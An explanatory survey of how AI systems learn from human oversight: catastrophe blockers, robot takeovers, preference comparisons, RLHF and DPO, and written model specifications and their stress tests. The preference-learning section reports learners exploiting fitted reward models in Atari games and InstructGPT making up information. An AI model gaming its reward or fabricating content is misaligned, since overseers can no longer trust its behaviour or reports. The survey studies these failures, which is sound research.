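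The time a person needs is the number of seconds per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of attempted catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A safer learner takes more of a person's time because it produces examples for the blocker less often. If an agent already avoided most catastrophes and attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year of watching.

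The Pong trial gives a little evidence, missing from the studies of teaching, about how reliably a person prevents disasters. The overseer allowed no catastrophes in roughly 20,000 observations. But the overseer could have missed one in only 120 of these, so the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 2.5%. The task was also easy, since the overseer only had to notice a paddle nearing the bottom of the screen in a slowed-down game.

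### Robots that learn from takeovers

Kelly and colleagues' learner imitates the person's corrections, so we can't expect it to do much better than the person. Luo, Xu and colleagues combined takeovers with a reward in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20–30 demonstrations and a classifier that detects from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. Collecting the images for the classifier takes about five minutes. The robot then practises while a person watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions. The system stores the takeovers with the demonstrations and draws half of its training data from that store.

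Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning that used the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. For the last two tasks in the table, where takeovers were impractical, the imitation learner received 50 and 200 demonstrations instead. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on every task in the table.

| Task | Training time for HIL-SERL | Success of imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
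|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | not given | not given |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

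Imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average across all the tasks, so the person's advice was good enough to learn from, even though copying it often failed. Practice with a reward let the robot find out which of the person's movements worked and do them faster.

Takeovers were essential for some tasks. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with more demonstrations, using 200 instead of the usual 20 or so, success fell to 48% on the memory card and to zero on the dashboard. Pan flipping still reached 100%. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks. Residual reinforcement learning, which adds corrections to a cloned policy, also scored zero on the memory card and the dashboard. Berthelot and colleagues had also found that this method does badly when it builds on a poor expert.

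Luo and colleagues found that takeovers worked best as short, specific corrections, with the robot left to explore in between. Long takeovers that complete the task can make the learner overestimate the value of its situation, especially early in training. The person had to watch throughout, but their share of time in control fell to zero as the robot improved.

These robots could fail without doing lasting damage, because a low-level controller limited the forces in the assembly tasks and a person or a script reset the scene after each attempt. The results are much weaker evidence about tasks in which one wrong move by the robot or its supervisor does lasting damage.

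Several groups have since tried to make each correction more useful. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), a robot arm learns each of five real tasks from 20 demonstrations and a person's corrections during practice. Like its successor *UniIntervene++*, *UniIntervene* (June 2026) uses a trained agent for some of the interventions. On five real tasks, it raised average success by 8.6% compared with HIL-SERL and cut human interventions by 57%.

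*BEE* starts from the observation that a person's corrections can be reliable in some directions and variable in others. Someone guiding a plug towards a socket might always correct a sideways error in the same way, but lift the plug by a different amount each time. The system predicts how much a correction would vary in each direction, and holds the robot closely to the correction only where the variation is small. On three real tasks and one simulated task, it succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two competing methods given the same amount of online data. A learner can therefore partly model human inconsistency, at least when it varies by direction.

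### Learning from the fact that someone intervened

A takeover is informative even if the person then controls the robot badly, because it shows that they disliked what the robot was doing. An earlier method, RLIF, uses only this signal, giving a negative reward whenever a person takes over. *UniIntervene++* notes that with this approach the learner does not have to assume that the person's corrections are nearly optimal.

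Learning to avoid interruptions can go wrong because there may be many ways to avoid them. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander. The supervisor intervened when the craft descended too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away from the ground.

Their analysis describes a policy by d(s, a), the share of time it spends taking action a in state s. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor intervenes there, the policy's intervention rate is

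I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a).

The possible values of d form a many-sided solid, and since I is linear, the policies with the lowest rate form one face of it. This face is a single point, the best policy, if the supervisor objects to every departure from the best action, but it is large and includes many useless policies if the supervisor objects to only one bad action in one state. RLIF in effect chooses the policy on this face that acts most randomly.

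Pronovost and colleagues instead choose the one that stays closest to a starting policy π₀, such as a clone of some demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, maximises the expected discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s)),

where the second term measures how far the new policy departs from π₀ in state s, and ω sets how much that matters. They prove that the result never triggers more interventions than π₀ did. In the lander test, RIFT learned to land. Across several simulated tasks, it beat RLIF by the most when interventions carried little information and π₀ was good. When they instead used a π₀ that had itself learned only to avoid interventions, RIFT stayed at its success rate of almost 50%, because π₀ held no other information about the task.

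All the supervisors in these experiments were programs. The analysis still gives a reason to collect both demonstrations and takeovers, because demonstrations indicate what the task is and takeovers rule out particular ways of doing it.

### When to take over

The timing of a takeover determines what the learner can learn from it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, October 2026) examines takeovers that come late. If a robot drifts off its path and the supervisor grabs the controls just before it hits a tree, the recording shows how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the path.

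They measured the effect on a simulated humanoid with a programmed expert, using HG-DAgger and equal amounts of expert data. The average reward was 4,165 when the expert stepped in early, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long one. Episodes terminated early about three times as often with the long delay as with the short one.

In the same study, real people supervised simulated cars, and they sometimes intervened late without being asked to. Some didn't react in time, while others saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover. Sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues also expect supervisors to become less attentive as a policy improves and they come to trust it.

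To correct for this, they ask the supervisor afterwards how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 (after a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to save the car). The method can then rank stretches of driving, because a stretch that made a tolerant supervisor intervene must have been worse than one that an equally strict or stricter supervisor let pass. It uses many such pairs to learn a cost for each action, including actions taken well before the takeover, and trains the policy to avoid high-cost actions.

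| Driving task | Runs ending in a crash or off the road, HG-DAgger | The same, with delay ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% |
| Left turn at a junction | 45% | 40% |

The motorway result required more than 2,200 human interventions, and a third of the runs still ended badly. Part of the gain came from extra recordings of the car driving unsupervised. Without those recordings, the figure was 50%. It was 58% when the researchers replaced the supervisors' ratings with rough guesses.

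Taking over too early also wastes expert actions. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, September 2026) studied robots that decide for themselves when to request a takeover, so that nobody has to watch them all the time. One simulated robot could open a drawer but had trouble grasping an object that lay at an unfamiliar angle. With the same number of expert actions, the retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78% of the time when the expert took over at step 80. The early takeovers had used a large share of those actions on opening the drawer, which the robot could already do.

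TimelyDAgger monitors the signals passing from the part of the robot's network that interprets images to the part that chooses actions. It requests help when these signals differ too much from those in successful demonstrations. Each takeover adjusts the threshold for the next attempt. If the expert starts by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, so the robot will request help sooner. If the robot would have made the same first moves as the expert, the request came too early, so it will wait longer.

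TimelyDAgger gave the best policy in 13 of 15 simulated settings. These simulations used a program as the expert and replaced the human supervisor with a rule that waited for a failure, so they don't show that the robot chooses when to ask for help better than an attentive person would. TimelyDAgger also did best in a real cable-plugging task, with 30 trials per method. Its threshold for asking resembles the similarity check in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, but it comes with no guarantee, and the robot won't ask for help if it is wrong in a situation that looks familiar.

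Zhao and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues. The most useful takeover starts after the part of the task the robot can already do and before it makes a mistake. A human supervisor who waits for a visible mistake will usually take over too late.

### Tasks and bodies that people cannot demonstrate

Demonstrating a task or correcting a mistake requires someone who can operate the robot reasonably well, whereas stopping it does not. People can manage two robot arms with a SpaceMouse, but a humanoid has many more joints to coordinate and hands with many moving parts. *ROVE* (2026) reports that people are often hesitant, inefficient or simply wrong when they take over a humanoid, and that a learner that treats their actions as expert learns these faults. It therefore learns to estimate the value of actions from recordings of mixed quality and uses the estimates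 to improve the policy. Zhu and colleagues used a programmed expert for their humanoid because people found it too difficult to control. Watkins and colleagues avoided the same problem with their four-legged robot by having a coach point out the route.

Some movements, such as the swing of a whip, are also too fast for a person to correct, so Luo and colleagues gave the Jenga robot 30 demonstrations and no takeovers. For flipping objects in a pan, the cloned policy succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200. The robot gained the precision it lacked from an hour of practice with a reward.

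If nobody can perform a task, nobody can record a demonstration of it or take over from the robot. A person may still be able to recognise success or tell which of two attempts went better. HIL-SERL's classifier, for example, learned to recognise success from labelled images.

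## Preference comparisons as a substitute for advice

People can sometimes recognise good behaviour that they can neither perform nor describe, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a training method for such tasks in which people only have to pick the better of two clips.

Preference comparisons rely on people finding it easier to judge behavior than to produce it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues expect this to hold for many tasks. They draw an analogy to the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point on a network exactly once. Finding such a trip can take extremely long, but checking a proposed one is quick.

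### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Christiano and colleagues' method runs three processes at the same time:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the current estimate of the reward.
2. A program picks two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them.
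3. A neural network adjusts its estimate of the reward to fit all the choices so far.

The third process needs a rule that connects rewards to choices, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model. If R₁ and R₂ are the total estimated rewards in the two clips, the model predicts that the person picks clip 1 with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Two clips with equal totals are equally likely to be preferred. If the totals differ by 1, the clip with the higher total has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 3, the chance is 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

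According to this formula, people almost never get an obvious pair wrong. Real people make occasional mistakes however obvious the answer is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. The prediction for a difference of 3 then falls to about 91%, and even a very large difference can't raise it above 95%.

The simulated robot learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers answered themselves in less than an hour. On eight standard robot tasks, learning from 700 comparisons per task came close to matching reinforcement learning with the true reward. The answers came mostly from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Depending on the task, human answers were usually at least half as efficient as those from a program that knew the true reward, and sometimes just as efficient.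 On one task they were better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the learner improved on most games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

People judged less than 1% of what the learners did, and each answer took three to five seconds. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information, so 900 choices convey at most 900 bits, about as much as 110 characters of plain text. Telling the delivery robot "north" conveys up to two bits. Choosing one of its 70 trillion policies for that small floor takes 46 bits, so a person would need at least 46 comparisons if nothing else narrowed the options. The backflip needed so few comparisons because the network generalised from each answer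 and the robot learned the movements by practising.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

The best-known use of this method is training language models. Here the situation is the conversation so far, the action is a whole response, and a demonstration is a response a person wrote.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, combined demonstrations with comparisons to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages:

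1. Contractors wrote responses, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A second network learned a reward from these rankings, using the Bradley-Terry model on each pair.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the model to earn this reward on 31,000 prompts, with no further human input. A penalty discouraged it from drifting far from the imitation stage.

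Both the demonstrations and the rankings helped. From worst to best, contractors rated the original GPT-3, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, the model that only imitated demonstrations, and the fully trained model. They preferred the fully trained model's responses to those of the imitation-only model about 73% of the time and to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They preferred even a version with less than a hundredth as many parameters to GPT-3. The final model used both kinds of data, so the experiment doesn't show that an hour of ranking responses helps more than an hour of writing demonstrations.

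Pairs of contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If every comparison had a right answer and contractors made independent mistakes, this rate would mean that each contractor was right about 84% of the time. But some of the disagreement probably reflects different tastes, which more labels would not remove. The reward network predicted the choices of contractors it had learned from 72% of the time and those of new contractors 70% of the time, about as often as two contractors agreed with each other.

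*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports that many leading models are still trained first on demonstrations and then on preferences. Some recent reasoning models have instead improved through reinforcement learning without the demonstration stage. Developers also use language models to write demonstrations and make comparisons, sometimes by applying written principles.

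### Training the policy on comparisons directly

Fitting a reward and then training on it is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward network. They started from the usual goal, which is to maximise the reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy. The reference is usually the model trained on demonstrations. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy for this goal is

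π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy considers two responses equally likely, and the reward of one is higher by 1. With β = 1, the best policy chooses the better response 73% of the time, just as often as people would prefer it. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time.

Solving the formula for the reward gives

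r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is very expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ then depends only on the two policies:

1 / (1 + exp(β log [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] − β log [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)])).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula. Each comparison makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is larger when the policy had implicitly ranked them in the wrong order. In tests on models with up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at summarising posts and answering single questions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits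 it with making training much simpler and more stable, and Raghavendra and colleagues say it is widely used in leading models.

DPO treats a comparison as a statement about how to act, namely to give this response rather than that one in this situation. Learning a policy this way is an older idea, and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) lists examples from 2012 onwards. But Rafailov and colleagues proved that the trained policy implicitly defines a reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison can therefore be treated mathematically as either advice about the policy or information about the reward, and which one it is depends on what people are judging when they choose.

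### What people judge when they compare

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose the clip with more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it by the end. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, because the scrape reduces the reward in the second, but the driving in the second is better.

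Under their regret model, described earlier, people compare the quality of the decisions instead. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)],

where V is a situation's value under the best policy. The first car ends in a much worse situation than it started in, so its regret is high.

To test whether regret or summed reward better predicts people's preferences, researchers taught people to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50. People then compared pairs of short routes, and the researchers analysed 1,812 choices by 50 people who had shown that they understood the task. The regret model assigned an average probability of about 57% to the choices people made (prediction error 0.57), compared with 54% for summed reward (0.62) and 50% for guessing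 (0.69). Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

When there was little data, between 18 and 90 choices, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model, but with 180 or more choices both always did. The researchers had collected some of the data to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than acting at random without it.

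Summed reward also has a theoretical weakness. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of -1 for each step, and we add 2 to the reward for every step. Two clips of the same length gain the same amount, so the model predicts the same choices as before. But each step now gives a reward of 1, so the robot does best by never reaching the door. Comparisons of equally long clips can distinguish these two rewards under the regret model but not under the summed-reward model.

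If people do judge by regret, a program that tries to fit a reward to their choices is actually fitting the advantage of each action. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that the learner can then take the action with the highest fitted value, without further reinforcement learning, so on this account a preference comparison is a form of advice about how to act.

Treating the fitted advantage as a reward does surprisingly little harm. If the fit is perfect, the best policy stays the same and the learner finds it faster. If the fit is imperfect, a loop of moves may have a positive total reward, and the learner will repeat it forever, like the robot that steps back and forward for praise. The researchers ran 1,080 tests on small grids, and using the fitted values as rewards gave different results from using them as advantages in 75. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total predicted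 which method would do better.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) applies the regret model to long sequences of actions. It replaces each action's advantage with the logarithm of that action's probability under the policy, so ordinary supervised learning is enough to train the policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version of this method.

The distinction currently matters less for language models. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, explain that most training treats each response as a complete task, so the two models of preference mostly coincide. Two responses to the same prompt start from the same situation, so the value of that situation cancels out when they are compared. The two preference models can differ again if people compare whole conversations or long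 pieces of work.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that a designer can influence which model people follow. They taught people the true rewards, then showed some of them each route's total reward and others its regret, without telling them to use these numbers. People's choices shifted towards whichever number they saw. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities had a similar effect in groups of ten. In an unfamiliar game, the training in summed reward still influenced people's choices but the training in regret did not, possibly because that training had tired them out. Changing the wording of the question helped in some cases, so what a comparison means depends partly on how someone asks for it.

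### Comparisons and demonstrations on the same budget

Raghavendra and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and comparisons. They did more than 1,000 training runs on summarising, giving helpful answers, following instructions and school mathematics, using models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, a mixture with a larger share of comparisons usually worked best, such as three comparisons for every demonstration. On three of the four tasks, a set of 5,000 examples that was one quarter demonstrations did as well as a set of 20,000 that was three quarters demonstrations.

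Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often gave answers without working, and it did not learn the required step-by-step format from 10,000 comparisons. Spending less than 10% of the budget on initial demonstrations raised performance on tests such as school mathematics by 15–20%.

A possible reason is that the DPO formula multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so a response that starts out extremely unlikely may stay unlikely. Suppose a worked solution is a million times less likely than a bare answer and its reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.1, the best policy makes the worked solution about 22,000 times more likely relative to the bare answer, but still chooses it only about 2% of the time. A demonstration, by contrast, can introduce behaviour that the model would hardly ever produce on its own.

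These budgets are measured in examples, not human effort. Raghavendra and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose what they pay people for such data. When GPT-4o produced the mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023, about twice as much as a comparison at $0.0011. The ratio could be quite different for people, since writing a good solution may take them many minutes.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, with 10,000 items of each kind. Descriptions, which give a score to a whole group of similar situations, generally led to the best policies, although demonstrations did best for a simulated swimmer. Programs generated all of the feedback. Some kinds would take people more work than others, since correcting a clip can require dozens of new actions while comparing two clips requires one choice.

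Neither study measured human time. Watkins and colleagues did give people 30 minutes for either coaching or demonstrating, but did not test comparisons. The evidence therefore supports using some demonstrations before comparisons, but it does not establish how many hours of comparisons an hour of demonstrations is worth.

Takeovers can provide more comparisons, because each correction shows that the person prefers the corrected behaviour to the original (*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, 2026).

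### Choices that mislead the learner

People can judge only what they can see. The standard rewards for simulated robots include a penalty for using too much force, but force is invisible in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from their tasks. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking contractors whether a response was potentially harmful, because answering required too much speculation about how someone would use the response. InstructGPT still made up information in 21% of its responses to tasks that called for using only the text provided, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors can prefer a model overall even though it often makes up information.

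Appearances can also conflict with the true reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots. For some pairs, most of them preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect, even though they could see the scores. They may have wanted something that the true reward left out, but a learner trained on their preferences would also be rewarded for looking graceful when that doesn't help with the task.

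Inconsistency seems to be a smaller problem, at least on simple tasks. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips and often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Policies trained on their ratings still did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings.

A more serious difficulty is that the learner searches for behaviour with a high estimated reward, including behaviour nobody has judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the learner in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. Leike and colleagues show similar results for three other Atari games, where a new agent trained on a fixed reward network earned more and more estimated reward while its real score collapsed. Both papers recommend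 collecting judgements throughout training, so that people can correct such behaviour when it appears.

Preference comparisons can replace advice only if the agent can survive its mistakes, because comparisons, like praise and blame, come after the behaviour. To prevent unacceptable outcomes, Leike and colleagues suggest also asking people about situations the agent has never visited.

### Approval of actions or a model of the goal

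Researchers also disagree about what a highly capable agent should learn from human judgements. Leike and colleagues want people's feedback to determine what the agent should achieve, through the reward, and reinforcement learning to find how to achieve it. The person then doesn't have to work out which of many earlier moves led to success, and the agent may find solutions that no person would have suggested. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that turned the game in its favour. By contrast, a person who gives demonstrations or judges each action's advantage must already know roughly how to do the task well.

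Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, defends a different approach against three objections in *Learn policies or goals?*, an essay on Arbital. He proposes an agent that takes whichever action its overseer would most approve of, instead of pursuing the outcomes the overseer wants.

One objection is the size argument described earlier, that a goal plus a model of the world is often the simplest way to represent a policy. Christiano replies that an agent seeking approval can use goals too. Someone who wanted an alien's approval could watch the aliens, infer what they value and help them get it. Such an agent would do about as well as one built to infer goals.

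Critics also say that collecting judgements of individual actions takes a lot of effort, while evidence about what people want is already plentiful. Christiano argues that the agent needs only enough judgements to confirm that the overseer approves of actions with good results, and that it can learn which results are good by observing people.

The last objection is that an agent seeking approval can never make better decisions than its overseer's judgement allows. Christiano answers that the overseer can consult another AI system of the same kind. He is optimistic as long as the two together can evaluate the agent's actions.

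He sees an advantage in this indirect route. An agent that treats its inferred goal as final will act on any mistake in it, whereas one that seeks approval can depart from the goal when it predicts that people would object. This is a reasonable but partial answer to the Atari failures, because the agent's prediction of approval also comes from a fitted model, and an agent that searches hard enough may find actions that the model wrongly rates highly.

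The two approaches differ less in practice than in principle. When a language model's training treats each response as a complete task, the reward network in effect predicts how much people will approve of one action. They differ more for the delivery robot. Someone can judge an outcome only after seeing where the robot ended up, but an overseer who knows about the stairs can disapprove of a move before the robot makes it.

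Approval in advance requires the overseer to foresee what an action will do. In Arbital's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, Christiano suggests making this easier by asking an AI system which alternative actions would have been better, then comparing the proposed action with those. He argues that scoring an action implicitly compares it with some unknown alternative, so an explicit comparison should be easier. The 2017 experiments fit this argument, since the researchers found that people were much more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Christiano also suggests checking only a small random share of decisions, so the overseer can spend much longer on each.

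Leike and colleagues propose similar help for judging outcomes. Reading a whole novel to judge it takes a long time, so one agent could summarise the plot while others check the grammar and character development. People would first train these helpers on the simpler tasks. The researchers leave open whether small mistakes by the helpers would lead to larger mistakes in the agent that learns from their assessments.

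## Written behaviour specifications for deployed language models

Developers of language models also write down in advance how a model should act. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic has written a constitution for its model Claude. These behaviour specifications are probably the largest current attempt to state a policy in words. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, report that developers around the world have begun to publish them, although little independent guidance exists on how to write one.

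Like R1's rules, a specification is advice that people give before the learner acts. But R1 followed its rules directly, while a language model usually has to learn a policy from the text through training. This training can fail even if the text is good, and it can't fix contradictions in the text.

### How text becomes a policy

Anthropic published an early method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The constitution was then a list of 16 short principles about avoiding harm, and training had two stages:

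1. The model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply. It criticises its own answer in the light of one of the principles, rewrites it, and later trains on the rewritten answer.
2. The model writes two answers to the same request, and an AI judge picks the one that fits a principle better. The rest of this stage works much as it did for InstructGPT, with the judge's choices in place of human rankings.

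People wrote the principles, but they didn't have to judge which answers were harmful. A single sentence could decide thousands of comparisons.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, also trains the model to reason about the specification. The model is first given a request with the relevant part of the specification, and works out how that part applies before it answers. An AI judge that has the specification selects the best attempts. The developers then train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers from the request alone. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that the judge scores highly.

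*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's more recent practice. Anthropic first trains the model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AI systems behave well, all written by language models. It then trains the model on conversations that show good answers to difficult questions, followed by reinforcement learning in a wide range of settings.

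Claude writes many of the conversations itself. It takes one section of the constitution, invents a user with a hard problem that the section applies to, and improves the user's message. It drafts an answer, then rereads the whole conversation alongside the section and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

All three methods save people a lot of time, because an AI model applies the text to each case. But the learner then gets its advice from a model's interpretation of the text, not from the people who wrote it. If the text is unclear, different interpretations will give the learner inconsistent advice.

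### Requests that set two values against each other

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for requests to which a specification gives no clear answer. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that brings the two values into conflict. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%. The language models also wrote two slanted versions of each request, one favouring each value. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts, over 410,000 requests remained.

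Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it), and placed the twelve answers on this scale. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the models' scores, taken for whichever value gives the larger figure. If two of five models score 5 and the other three score 1, the disagreement is 1.96. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high. At least two answers must then be three or more points apart, because a standard deviation can't exceed half the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Most of the models diverged on more than 70,000 of 300,000 clearly distinct requests.

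Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow the Model Spec. If the Spec were clear and the training worked, these five should have behaved alike. Three AI judges read the complete Spec and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models broke the Spec on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When five very different answers to a request all break the Spec, it may be that no answer can comply with it.

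One such request was about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One model's answer stressed fairness to poorer customers, while another's stressed the market. According to the judges, both answers broke the principles of being objective and having no agenda. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Spec doesn't settle what counts as objective on a question like this, where any position may reflect some values.

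Contradictions in the text explain only part of the pattern. At least one OpenAI model failed on 23.9% of requests drawn at random, and all five failed on 1.1%. For requests on which these models disagreed strongly, the figures were 82.1% and 5.1%. So among requests on which at least one model failed, the share on which all five failed rose only from about 5% to 6%. Much of the increase in shared failures may be because these requests are harder.

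The judges often read the Spec differently. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of the answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected to 35.5% and 36.5%. On average, two judges agreed 72% of the time, compared with 52% if they had objected at random at the same overall rate.

In one case, a parent asked a model for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate. The Spec calls for accuracy but doesn't specify whether an omission can violate that requirement. Model judges like these also supply training signals, so a learner could receive opposite advice about the same answer.

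The stress test also found gaps in the specification, even where no model broke a rule. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items for self-defence. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges passed every answer, so the specification gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

### Searching the text for contradictions

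A year later, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, examined the text of the Model Spec of 18 August 2026 without testing any model's behaviour. They split the text into 405 rules with the help of a coding agent. Each rule has a condition under which it applies and a required outcome. They kept the rules in ordinary language because translation into formal logic tends to lose the difference between "may", "should" and "must".

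The Model Spec can cover almost any conversation with far fewer rules than R1 needed to configure computers. A language model already contains a great deal of knowledge about the world, so OpenAI mainly has to specify what it wants, but this leaves much more to the model's interpretation.

Every rule in the Spec also has one of five levels of authority, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones. Xie and colleagues therefore looked for conflicts only within a level. Two rules conflict if their conditions could both hold in a situation where no response achieves both outcomes, even after accounting for the Spec's examples and exceptions.

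The 405 rules form over 80,000 pairs, most of them about unrelated behaviour, so the researchers sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups and had Claude Opus 5 check each group five times for inconsistencies. To report one, the model had to describe a concrete situation and explain why no response would satisfy both rules and why nothing else in the Spec resolved the conflict. It reported 13, and two human reviewers confirmed the five in the table.

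| Situation | One rule | The other rule |
|---|---|---|
| A user submits code that contains a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back | Change nothing the user didn't ask to change | Code meant for use should normally run without syntax errors |
| A local law requires the model to leave something out and forbids it to mention this | Obey the applicable law | Tell the user about anything left out for legal reasons |
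| A developer's program needs only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" | Return the output without comment | Point out false premises |
| A user wants a fictional monologue in favour of slavery | Help with creative work without imposing an objective view | State clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong |
| A parent who has put a child at risk asks to hear that she isn't a bad mother | The model may be polite to avoid making worries about self-image worse | Do not flatter |

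The last case is weaker than the others. One rule only permits politeness, so an honest answer would break neither.

Requiring proof of each inconsistency made a large difference. When Claude Opus 5 only listed inconsistencies in the same groups of rules, it reported 221, of which the reviewers confirmed three. When it read the whole Spec in a single prompt, it reported 16 and the reviewers confirmed none, often because a nearby exception already resolved the apparent conflict. The full method cost about $56, which is cheap enough to repeat whenever the Spec changes.

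Five inconsistencies among 405 rules is a good result, but it is unknown how many the search missed. The search was also limited to pairs of rules that directly conflict, so it would not detect a vague rule, such as the one about objectivity, or a situation for which no rule exists. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

### From detailed rules to reasons

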